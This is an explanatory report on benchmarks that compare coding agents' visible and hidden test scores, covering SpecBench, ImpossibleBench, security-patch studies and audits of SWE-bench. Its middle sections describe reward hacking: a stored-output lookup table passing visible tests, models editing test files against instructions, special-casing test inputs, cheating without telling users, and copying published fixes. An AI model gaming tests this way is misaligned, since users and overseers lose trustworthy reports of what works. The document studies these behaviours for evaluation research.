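- The core rate counts a checkpoint if the program passes the tests of its main behaviour.
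- The isolated rate requires the program to pass all the tests that are new at that checkpoint, including those for unusual inputs and errors.
- The strict rate requires all of these and also the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints.

GPT-6 Astra has a core rate of about 69 percent and a strict rate of about 16 percent. Both rates come from the same programs, and every checkpoint that meets the strict standard also meets the core standard, so the rates can be subtracted. At about 53 percent of checkpoints, the program did the main thing the specification asked for but failed on something else, either in the new work or in an earlier feature.

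The strict rate can be low even if an agent makes few mistakes, because mistakes carry over. Suppose an agent works through five checkpoints and makes one mistake at the first, such as accepting a party of zero people, and never fixes it. If the later checkpoints add no new test of that case, the program meets the core standard at all five checkpoints and the isolated standard at four. It never meets the strict standard, because the test it failed at the first checkpoint is run again at every later one.

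An agent can therefore have a low strict rate without making a new mistake at each checkpoint, though a user would still have a faulty program at all five. Comparing the strict and isolated rates shows how much of the shortfall comes from old requirements, whether the agent broke them later or never met them.

### Rebuilding circuits

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, November 2026), by a separate team, applies the idea of ProgramBench to hardware. An agent is given a simulated chip but can't see inside it. The agent sets the chip's input pins, advances the clock and reads the output pins. It then has to submit a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, that behaves like the chip. The 18 tasks include processors, an image decoder and a circuit for network traffic.

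A chip's output can depend on what happened many clock cycles earlier, so an agent may need to try a particular sequence of inputs to discover a rule. In the harder "black-box" setting, the agent knows little more about most pins than their numbers and widths. In the "guided" setting, it also learns what the circuit is for and what each pin does. Gou and colleagues tried six models twice on every task in both settings, for 432 attempts in total.

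Hidden test cases compare the submitted circuit with the original. A case passes only if every compared output matches at every sampled moment. The functional score F is the share of cases passed, with each case weighted by its length in clock cycles. A second score, S, compares the power use, area and delay of the circuit with those of the original, whose own S is 1. The overall reward r is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.5F + 0.5S & \text{if every case passes} \\ 0.5F & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

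The rule gives some credit for partial success, but a circuit that fails even one case loses the entire second half of the score. A circuit as efficient as the original earns 1 if it passes every case and just under 0.5 if it fails one short case.

The models passed every case in 12.0 percent of black-box attempts and 14.8 percent of guided ones, and no model ever fully rebuilt eight of the 18 circuits. The average functional scores were higher, at 24.6 and 30.9 percent respectively. Of the 432 attempts, 219 scored zero, 58 passed every case and 155 fell in between. Of the 74 that scored above 99 percent, 16 failed at least one case.

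Two models produced all but two of the full passes.

| Model and setting | Average functional score | Attempts that passed every case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, black-box | 74.3% | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, black-box | 64.5% | 14 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, guided | 77.9% | 16 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, guided | 68.0% | 14 of 36 |

In the black-box setting, GPT-6 Astra's functional score was almost ten points higher than Claude Opus 5.5's, but it had two fewer full passes out of 36. That difference in passes could easily be chance, but the higher functional score did not come with more finished circuits. GPT-6 Astra's functional score in this setting exceeded its full-pass rate by 41 points.

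The models could recover fine detail. In one black-box attempt, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt a circuit that breaks a signal into its component frequencies. It worked out an unusual rounding rule and found that some internal counters reset during a pause in the input while others continued. Its circuit passed all 101 cases.

On the network circuit, GPT-6 Astra scored above 99 percent in all four attempts but failed the same two cases each time. Both concerned replies in the protocol that computers on a local network use to find each other's hardware addresses. Other failures arose when two protocols competed for the same output. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the two hardware-address cases in all four of its attempts, so they were possible to pass.

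Gou and colleagues attribute such failures to the agents' choice of experiments. Agents could have sent the chip any input that the hidden tests used, but they mostly confirmed that ordinary operations worked. They rarely tried cases where two possible explanations of the chip's behaviour would predict different outputs, such as an interrupted exchange. Running more experiments didn't help by itself, as how often an agent used the probe had almost no correlation with its functional score (−0.10) across the 432 attempts. In one guided attempt at the network circuit, GPT-6 Astra ran 26 comparisons of its own and found no mismatch. The hidden tests then showed that the circuit never sent one required signal and gave a wrong destination address when protocols interacted.

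## Experiments that compare visible tests with hidden tests

An agent's program can do well on the agent's own checks and still fail hidden tests, as GPT-6 Astra's network circuit did. Researchers can measure how much such results overstate a program's correctness by writing two sets of tests for one specification. The model sees the first set while it writes the program, and the researchers grade the program on the second, hidden set.

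The comparison is fair only if the hidden tests check only what the specification requires. For the bill-splitting function, a visible test with three people and a hidden test with seven would be fair, because the written requirements cover both cases. A hidden test of who pays the odd cent would be unfair, because the requirements don't cover it.

### More tests for HumanEval

Liu, Xia and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), though its scores are now of historical interest. They suspected that HumanEval had too few tests to catch faulty programs, so they built a tool called EvalPlus to write more. For each problem, ChatGPT read the reference solution and proposed about 30 inputs. EvalPlus then produced about 1,000 more by making small changes to those inputs, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from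 a list. It ran the reference solution on each input to get the correct output. This gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, an average of 764 per problem.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 percent on the original tests to 76.2 percent on the larger set, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2 to 63.4 percent. Two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT on the original tests did so on the larger set.

One of the faulty programs had to return the items that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them correctly, but then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. With the original inputs, the items happened to come out in the right order anyway.

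The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues picked about 16 tests per problem that were good at exposing faults, and GPT-4 scored 78.0 percent on them, almost as low as on the full set. They also found errors in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, 11 percent of the total. One solution rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date, and no original test had exposed the mistake.

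The models in this experiment couldn't run either set of tests or get other feedback, so unless GPT-4 had memorized the original tests in training, its 12-point loss did not come from tailoring programs to them. Weak tests alone can produce a large difference between the two scores.

### SpecBench

Coding agents can run the visible tests repeatedly and change their code until it passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well the resulting code does on hidden tests. The team works at Weco AI, a company that develops software for automated code improvement. In each of the benchmark's 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete system. The smallest is a parser for JSON, a common data format, and the largest is the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Their reference versions have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines of code. For each task, the agent receives a written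 specification, starter code with unfinished functions and, on average, 59 visible tests. The hidden set averages 93 tests.

The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. In SQL, JOIN matches rows from two tables, such as employees and departments. GROUP BY gathers rows into groups, such as one per department, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition, such as a minimum size. A hidden test might use all three in one query to list every department with more than ten employees.

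Zhao and colleagues argue that the hidden tests add no new requirements. The specification covers the combinations and tells the agent that people will use the features together, and a reference program passes both sets. Their measure is

$$\Delta = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{hidden pass rate}$$

Because Δ compares two partial pass rates, it doesn't measure how far a program is from passing every test. A program that passes 90 percent of each set has a Δ of zero, but it still fails one test in ten.

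The experiments consisted of about 2,000 runs with three agents. OpenAI's Codex used the model GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode used several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code. The researchers tried three search methods, which differed in how they chose the earlier version to build on and the final version to keep.

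In most settings the visible scores were close to 100 percent. Claude Code's hidden scores were roughly 43 to 48 points lower, depending on the search method. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, tended to have a smaller Δ, though it never reached zero. All the models had nearly the same visible scores, so a customer couldn't have used those scores alone to tell which model built the better systems. The figures describe agents from early 2026, and all three developers have since had newer models to use.

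Longer search didn't reliably reduce Δ. For each agent, the average Δ of the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout the search, and the 90th percentile, which the worst tenth of runs exceed, often rose. An earlier study by the same team, reprinted in an appendix, found a clearer trend when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. After 10 rounds of changes, the share of tasks with a speedup in isolated tests was 26.4 points higher than the share with a speedup in real use, and after 100 rounds it was 57.8 points higher. That study measured speed, though, and a part that runs faster alone may fail to speed up the whole system for ordinary engineering reasons.

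Larger tasks had worse extreme cases. The 90th percentile of Δ rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst Δ was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But the R² was only 0.21, which is usually read to mean that length accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The slope also describes the worst runs, not typical ones. The long tasks are different kinds of software from the short ones, and a compiler may be harder than a JSON parser for reasons other than length, so the slope doesn't predict what would happen if a given program grew tenfold.

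### Exploiting the tests and failing honestly

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and count any positive value as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to track. In one case that fits the term exactly, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. In one run, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line lookup table. It had run the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs. The table recognised each of these programs and returned the stored result, so it passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method kept the table and discarded the real compiler because it ranked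 versions by their visible scores.

On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each SQL feature. Each piece worked alone, but the code for GROUP BY couldn't find the columns that a JOIN had brought in from another table. One such database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate reward hacking. When they sorted the generated programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits and far more failures caused by features that didn't work together or by unusual inputs.

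The formula pⁿ shows how an agent can produce a large Δ without trying to game the tests. Suppose an agent fixes its database until it passes every visible test, and each feature then works on 90 percent of new inputs. If failures are independent, a query that combines three features works about 73 percent of the time, so Δ is about 27 points.

The label "reward hacking" fits Claude's C Compiler, which appears in the same paper, even less well. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under human supervision, and nobody tuned it to SpecBench. Its developers relied on GCC's "torture" tests, which check that a compiler handles valid programs correctly. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three inputs to a function that takes two. Zhao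 and colleagues count the 14.5-point difference as reward hacking, but the simpler explanation is that the torture tests contained no such programs, so nobody noticed the fault.

That 14.5-point figure may also be too small. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the torture tests, so they were not really hidden from this compiler's developers. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed about 66 percent of the other 149, and Δ on those was about 31 points.

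Δ is informative only alongside the hidden pass rate, because a bad program can also have a low Δ. A compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests, so its Δ is zero. The genuine compiler that the search discarded had a Δ of 10 points but failed more than half of the hidden tests.

A third set of tests would help separate exploitation from honest failure. These tests would check single features, as the visible ones do, but with new inputs. A lookup table would fail them because it has no stored answers for the new inputs. A database whose features work alone but not together would pass them and fail only the queries that combine features.

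Another approach is to inspect the program itself, since a table of stored test outputs is easy to recognise in code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting reward hacking in clear cases. Hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible tests. On the database task, Δ fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agents could evidently make the features work together once failing tests revealed the problem. However, this task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth nine points. On the C compiler task, Δ rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. More visible tests help an agent that can combine the features but needs feedback to find its mistakes. If the combinations are too hard for the model, the extra tests may only give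 it more cases to patch one by one.

Both kinds of failure leave the user without a working database, but they need different remedies. Stricter instructions or locked test files can stop an agent from exploiting tests, but they don't help it make JOIN and GROUP BY work together.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured test exploitation separately from honest failures by giving models tests that contradicted the specification. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and either changed the expected result of one test or added a second test that contradicted the first. In the main experiments, they told the models to follow the written description and to stop and report any conflict.

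A test of this kind for the bill function could require shares of 33, 33 and 35 cents for a bill of 100 cents. Those shares add up to 101, so any function that passes the test breaks the specification. A model that only lacks skill will usually fail the test, so its mistakes don't inflate the measured rate of cheating.

Models from 2025 often passed these impossible tests, especially in large codebases. Some edited the test files despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test input, returned a different answer on the second call, or created an object that compared as equal to any text. Hiding the tests reduced this pass rate to almost zero but lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the test files read-only prevented edits but not the other tricks. On short programming problems, one model cheated almost every time under the original wording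 and almost never under stricter wording.

Even this design can't establish a model's intent. In one task, a model had to stop database code from using outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. The model complied with the test and described its choice as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

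More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports 600 attempts at impossible coding tasks from September and October 2026, 120 by each of five models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 attempts and reported the contradictory test in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts, though it never edited the test file. The same model had never chosen the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, so its stated choices didn't predict its behavior. Three of the five models cheated at least once, and they clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27 percent of those cases.

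Studies disagree on whether models cheat more on harder tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty coding tasks and found that more models tended to attempt reward hacking on the harder ones. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. The studies' designs may explain the disagreement. If honest success is possible, a model has more reason to look for a shortcut on a hard task. An impossible test rules out honest success however easy the original task was, and an easy task takes a model less time to understand before it can find a trick.

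*Coding or Cheating?* also concludes that recent Claude models have largely stopped the reward hacking that users had reported earlier. These models could still have a large Δ on SpecBench, because a model that never exploits a test can still write a database whose features don't work together.

### Security patches that stop the crash

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) of Northwestern University collected 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, they had an input or short program that triggered it, usually causing a crash, and the tests that the project's developers added when they fixed it. A patch had to prevent the bug in ten runs of the triggering input and pass both the project's existing tests and the developers' new ones.

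One bug was in the range() function of PHP, a programming language for websites. The function lists the values between two endpoints, and it crashed when one was a number and the other an empty list. A cautious patch could make the function raise an error in the affected code unless both endpoints are text. This would stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but it would also reject the number 9.9 with the text '0', a pair that PHP is meant to accept. The developers' patch still accepts that pair, and their new test checks this.

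Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 wrote 101 patches that stopped the crash, but 33 of them failed the developers' new tests. Nearly all patches passed the existing tests, so those tests were little help in finding the faulty ones. Le and colleagues argue that a patch which hides a crash but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance.

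Their own figures contradict their statement that success on the developers' tests rose much more slowly than success at stopping crashes. From the oldest model to the newest, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 points, and the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose by 16.9. The difference between the two rates shrank from 33.9 to 29.5 points, though it is still large.

These results can't be explained by agents exploiting a visible crash test, because the agents had a description of the bug but not the input that triggered it. Le and colleagues provided that input in a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.0. For 62 bugs in the language Go, the agent received a short, readable program that triggered the bug. This mainly helped the agent pass the visible test. The number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers'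 tests rose only from 26 to 30. For the C and C++ bugs, where most of the inputs were unreadable data files, providing them changed neither rate. Each condition was run only once, so a change of four patches could be chance.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the developers' tests may also be incomplete or too narrow, so they can pass a flawed patch or fail a sound one. Still, the results give reason to doubt very high scores on benchmarks that mainly check for a crash. According to *PatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 percent of the 300 tasks in one such benchmark, SEC-bench. The paper warns that the patches may only suppress the known crash and that the model may have memorized published fixes.

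Other evidence is more favourable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in security research, reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81 to 84 percent of real vulnerabilities on a different benchmark. Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, and maintainers of the Linux kernel have accepted fixes from another agent. Models can therefore write patches that satisfy maintainers, but their success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

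Hidden tests also lose their value if an agent can find the official answer. With web search switched on, one agent in the Northwestern study downloaded the developers' fix within its first four actions. Another found a nearly identical earlier fix in the project's version history, which a human programmer might also have consulted. Both patches passed the developers' tests.

Cursor, which sells a coding tool, used an AI agent to audit runs on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of changes to existing software. In 63 percent of the successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked the version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Copied fixes had made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most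 of those tasks without copying. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Comparing visible and hidden scores wouldn't have revealed the copying, because a copied official fix passes both sets of tests.

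## Experiments that change the specification, and audits of the tests

A failed hidden test can be the fault of the model, the task description or the test itself. The bill-splitting function that overcharges the last person breaks a written requirement, so the model made a mistake. If the customer had left that requirement out, the same function would do everything the customer asked for, and the fault would be in the description. If the function splits every bill correctly but fails because the test calls a function named "split_evenly", a name that isn't in the description, the test is wrong.

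To find out how much each cause contributes, some researchers change the specification, keep the tests and measure how far the score falls. Others examine existing benchmarks and count the faulty tests.

### Defects in short descriptions

In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write three defective versions of each problem description in HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners. The incomplete version omits something essential, the ambiguous version allows several readings, and the contradictory version contains conflicting demands. In one MBPP task, the function must return the n smallest items from a dataset. The incomplete version mentions only "items from a dataset", the ambiguous one has "the smallest of a data group", and the contradictory one adds "but return one item only" to the original sentence. Five researchers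 checked that each version read naturally and had the intended defect, and the team corrected those that failed.

GPT-4 and six open models, all now old, then each wrote one program per version. The tests stayed the same. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over the seven models.

| Benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.7% | 45.5% | 40.4% | 6.6% |
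| MBPP | 42.1% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 17.0% |

Larbi and colleagues summarise the losses as 20 to 40 points, but every model lost between 34 and 78 points on the contradictory versions of HumanEval.

That collapse doesn't reveal much about programming skill. In one HumanEval problem, the function must find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. The contradictory version declares the inputs and the result to be text, but the tests still use whole numbers, so a model that follows the new declaration fails. A model that pointed out the contradiction, which is the sensible response, would have received no credit for it.

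The models were also poor at noticing defects. In a separate test, they sorted 300 original and 300 altered descriptions into clear and unclear ones. They scored between −0.1 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. When asked what was wrong with a description, they almost always named something irrelevant.

Most of the incorrect programs ran normally but returned wrong results, so a user who checked only that they ran would have missed the errors. On HumanEval, 24 percent of GPT-4's programs failed this way with the original descriptions, 54 percent with the incomplete ones, 65 percent with the ambiguous ones and 89 percent with the contradictory ones.

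For programs that crashed, Larbi and colleagues link each defect in the descriptions to particular kinds of error. The link is convincing for incomplete descriptions, which led to 37 percent of all type errors, compared with 22 percent for the original descriptions. A type error occurs when a program treats one kind of data as another, and the incomplete descriptions often didn't say what kind of data to expect. The link is weak for contradictory descriptions, which Larbi and colleagues associate with undefined names and invalid values, because the original descriptions led to more errors of both kinds.

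### Descriptions that repeat themselves

A one-line description usually states each requirement only once, so a single omission can remove it entirely. Four of the same researchers therefore repeated the experiment with longer descriptions, comparing HumanEval with LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming competition problems (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*). Each LiveCodeBench problem has a full description, limits on the input, a section on formats and several worked examples, so the same requirement often appears more than once.

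They tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and made one change at a time. The table gives the average change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points.

| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

In both studies, omissions substantially lowered scores on HumanEval, even for stronger models. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved about 96 percent of the original problems and lost 9.7 points when a constraint was missing. The missing constraint therefore caused roughly seven in ten of their failures on the shortened descriptions.

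The average loss from an omission was smaller than the 22 points in the earlier study, possibly because Akli and colleagues kept the worked examples, which many of the earlier rewrites had dropped. In one problem, the function must insert a number between every two neighbours in a list. The shortened description omits where the number goes, but the example still shows 1, 2, 3 becoming 1, 4, 2, 4, 3.

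The studies differ on whether the harm extends to longer descriptions. Akli and colleagues attribute the near-zero losses on LiveCodeBench to repetition, since a model can recover a missing requirement from an example or a format section. Their design can't isolate this effect, though it is plausible. The models solved only 24 percent of the original LiveCodeBench problems on average, so they had fewer successes to lose, but the loss was also smaller as a share of those successes, at about 4 percent compared with 16 percent on HumanEval. The kind of line deleted also differed. Many of those deleted from LiveCodeBench only limited the size of the input, for example to numbers up to a billion, which can affect which method is fast enough but rarely changes the right answer. Despite the near-zero average, GPT-5 mini, the model with the highest original score, lost 4 points.

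Small average losses can also hide large changes in both directions. With vaguer wording, the average model solved 41 LiveCodeBench problems it had failed before and failed 43 it had solved. Akli and colleagues argue that certain words lead a model to a memorized method that doesn't fit the problem. In one problem about exchanging currencies between countries, a model worked backwards from the last country and missed money that should have carried forward. When the description used "resource" instead of "currency", the model worked forwards and got the right answer.

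Chance could explain most of these improvements, as Akli and colleagues acknowledge. Any change of wording may affect whether a model solves a borderline problem. At least two models newly solved the same problem in 69 cases when the wording was vaguer and in 27 when a constraint was missing. If each model's new successes had been spread randomly across the problems, the expected numbers would be about 58 and 31. The study therefore gives little reason to make descriptions vague on purpose. It didn't include contradictions, so the heavy losses they caused in the earlier study may well occur with longer descriptions too.

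### Writing the specification before the program

On ProgramBench, an agent can find any required behaviour by running the original program, so requirements that a customer left out can't explain the agent's failures. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent does better on the benchmark if it writes down the program's behaviour before coding.

They split each task between two agents that used the same model. The first ran the original program with extreme inputs, invalid inputs and combinations of options. It recorded what it found in a document with six headings, such as output format, error patterns and edge cases. The second agent read this document and wrote the program, and could still run the original if something was unclear. They compared this setup with a single agent that did both jobs in the usual harness.

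The average partial pass rate rose for all four models, by between 2.7 and 7.2 points. For GPT-5.5 at its "high" setting, it rose from 59.0 to 65.1 percent. The number of tasks on which GPT-5.5 passed at least 95 percent of the tests rose from 3 to 13 out of 200. Chen, Chang and colleagues don't report how many of the new programs passed every test.

The method also raised the average cost of a task, from $2.54 to $5.85 for GPT-5.5 and by about half for the other three models. Chen, Chang and colleagues argue that extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because the single agents always stopped on their own, long before their limit of 1,000 turns. But the researchers didn't test whether a single agent would also improve if the harness made it continue.

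The starting point of 3 tasks for GPT-5.5 also looks low, since the same model and setting had reached the 95 percent level on 10 tasks on the May 2026 leaderboard. Writing the specification first may therefore help less than the rise from 3 to 13 suggests, and the "xhigh" setting had already achieved more without it.

The study includes a review of 50 failed tests from the two-agent runs. In 26 cases, the document described the behaviour correctly and completely, but the program didn't follow it. For instance, a program might list a command in its help text and then reject it, or accept an option that had no effect. In another 20 cases, the document omitted the behaviour (5), misdescribed it (2) or described it too imprecisely (13). The test environment caused the other 4 failures.

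With only 50 cases, the true share of coding mistakes could easily be 40 or 65 percent instead of 52. Still, the agents were responsible for 46 of the 50 failures, either because they didn't explore the original program well enough or because they didn't implement what they found.

A single agent can lose a requirement in the same way. One ProgramBench task is to rebuild gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates and has a large library of functions. On its fourth turn, GPT-5.5 displayed the full list of function groups. It never mentioned six of those groups again and left them out of its program, which failed 126 tests.

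### Tests that are too narrow or too weak

In SWE-bench, by contrast, the agent has no reference program to consult, and the tests come from changes that programmers made for their own projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Its model o3 hadn't solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts, so they probably include a larger share of faulty problems than the rest of the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the 138.

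In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the solution that the description didn't mention. One problem concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code and draws diagrams of programs. A user wanted the diagrams to take account of type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the project's programmers created for their own fix. A patch fails if it has no function of that name, even if it solves the user's problem.

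In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, programmers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one function at once. The benchmark's description covers only one, but its tests check all three. The remaining 5.1 percent had other flaws.

Tests can also be too weak, so that an incomplete patch passes. OpenAI also looked for this fault in its next audit, which covered SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these in depth, and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken after reviewing their findings, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, teams of five engineers reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken, or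 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the agents' review did so in only 4.1 percent. Weak tests are hard to spot because a reviewer has to think of a wrong program that would pass. The estimate of 30 percent may also be too low, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get the same close review.

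Narrow tests make correct programs look faulty, which lowers the rate of full resolution and usually makes the gap look larger than it is. Weak tests do the opposite. Let q be the true share of correct programs, a the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and b the share of faulty programs that they accept. Then

$$\text{measured rate of full resolution} = q(1-a) + (1-q)\,b$$

Suppose that 80 of 100 programs are correct, and that the tests reject 10 percent of the correct programs and accept 30 percent of the faulty ones. The measured rate is 78 percent, close to the true 80 percent, although the tests misjudged 14 programs. If a better model gets 95 of 100 right, the measured rate with the same tests is 87 percent. Narrow tests therefore distort scores more as models improve, because there are more correct programs to reject and fewer faulty ones to accept.

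The effect on the gap also depends on how many tests fail. A patch that correctly fixes the one SymPy bug described fails only the tests for the other two bugs, so it looks nearly correct and adds to the gap. In the pylint case, the missing name prevents the whole test file from loading, so every test in that file fails and the partial pass rate falls along with full resolution. METR has separately checked how often tests wrongly reject patches.

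### What a score of 97 percent means

Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. On its final leaderboard for the benchmark, dated 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first, solving 485 of the 500 problems (97.0 percent). DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored above 96 percent.

These scores are suspiciously high given OpenAI's audit. The auditors found about 82 flawed problems, 16.4 percent of the benchmark, that they considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Opus 5 failed only 15 problems on the whole benchmark, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82.

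Memory is a likely explanation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized material, each reproduced details of published fixes. Gemini did so from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI did not test Opus 5, which came out later. Opus 5 may have inferred some of the required names from the surrounding code.

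The score is still evidence of skill. Even if all 15 failures fell outside the 82 flawed problems, Opus 5 solved 403 of the other 418, or 96.4 percent. But these problems have been public for years, and OpenAI didn't audit 362 of them, so weak tests may have let some incomplete patches through. The problems are also mostly small. By the benchmark's estimates, 455 of the 500 would take a person less than an hour. A programmer who gives Opus 5 a new and larger task can't assume a 97 percent chance of a complete solution.

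SWE-bench Pro has a similar problem. The best score that OpenAI cites is 80.3 percent, so that model failed about 20 percent of the tasks. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks it passed make up at least 10 percent of the benchmark. Weak tests, memorization and lucky guesses could each have contributed.

### When a question would have helped

Some researchers think that models fail mostly because people leave out part of what they want. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, argue that agents have the necessary skill but don't know when to ask for help. They took 150 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 tasks from a database benchmark. Annotators changed each task in three to five places by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. The agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the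 colleague supplied the right information if a question addressed one of these problems.

Given all the information, four models from early 2026 solved 67 to 85 percent of the programming tasks within three attempts, but they solved only 1 to 9 percent when they had to ask for it. The gap is partly due to the selection of tasks, since Trinh and colleagues kept only those that models almost never passed without asking. It also reflects the formula pⁿ. The agents resolved only 24 to 36 percent of the individual problems, and at 36 percent each, an agent would resolve all four problems in a typical task less than 2 percent of the time. A smaller model asked better questions and solved more tasks after training that rewarded good questions.

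An agent can't ask many of these questions at the start. In one database task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defined "quick". The agent might notice this only after finding that the database has no such category. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the problems when it could explore the data, but 11 percent when it had just the task description.

In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent questions a simulated client who knows the full requirements, then builds the software without further help. The 100 tasks come from real jobs on the freelancing website Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. A separate copy of the agent answers roughly five questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 percent on these questions, but its software passed every test on only 67 percent of tasks.

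Misunderstanding the clients, without any bad coding, could account for all of GPT-6 Astra's failures, even though it had an opportunity to ask questions. By the formula pⁿ, an agent with an 87.5 percent chance of understanding each of five requirements would understand all five in only 51 percent of tasks.

Missing information causes many failures, and even a specification in formal logic can leave out a requirement. But missing information can't explain every failure, because SpecBench's written specifications covered the combinations of features that agents got wrong, and on ProgramBench agents had access to the original program throughout. The share of failures it causes is probably largest for short requests that depend on a customer's unstated preferences, and smallest where the agent has a complete reference.

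Asking the user a question helps most when only a person knows the answer, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as quick, or when two instructions conflict. If the agent can run the original program, an experiment will usually give a more exact answer than a person could. Asking doesn't help when the agent has the right requirement but implements it wrongly, or when the test is bad. If a model had asked the pylint user what to call the new function, the user would probably have replied that any name would do, and the patch would still have failed.

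## Repeated runs of the same task

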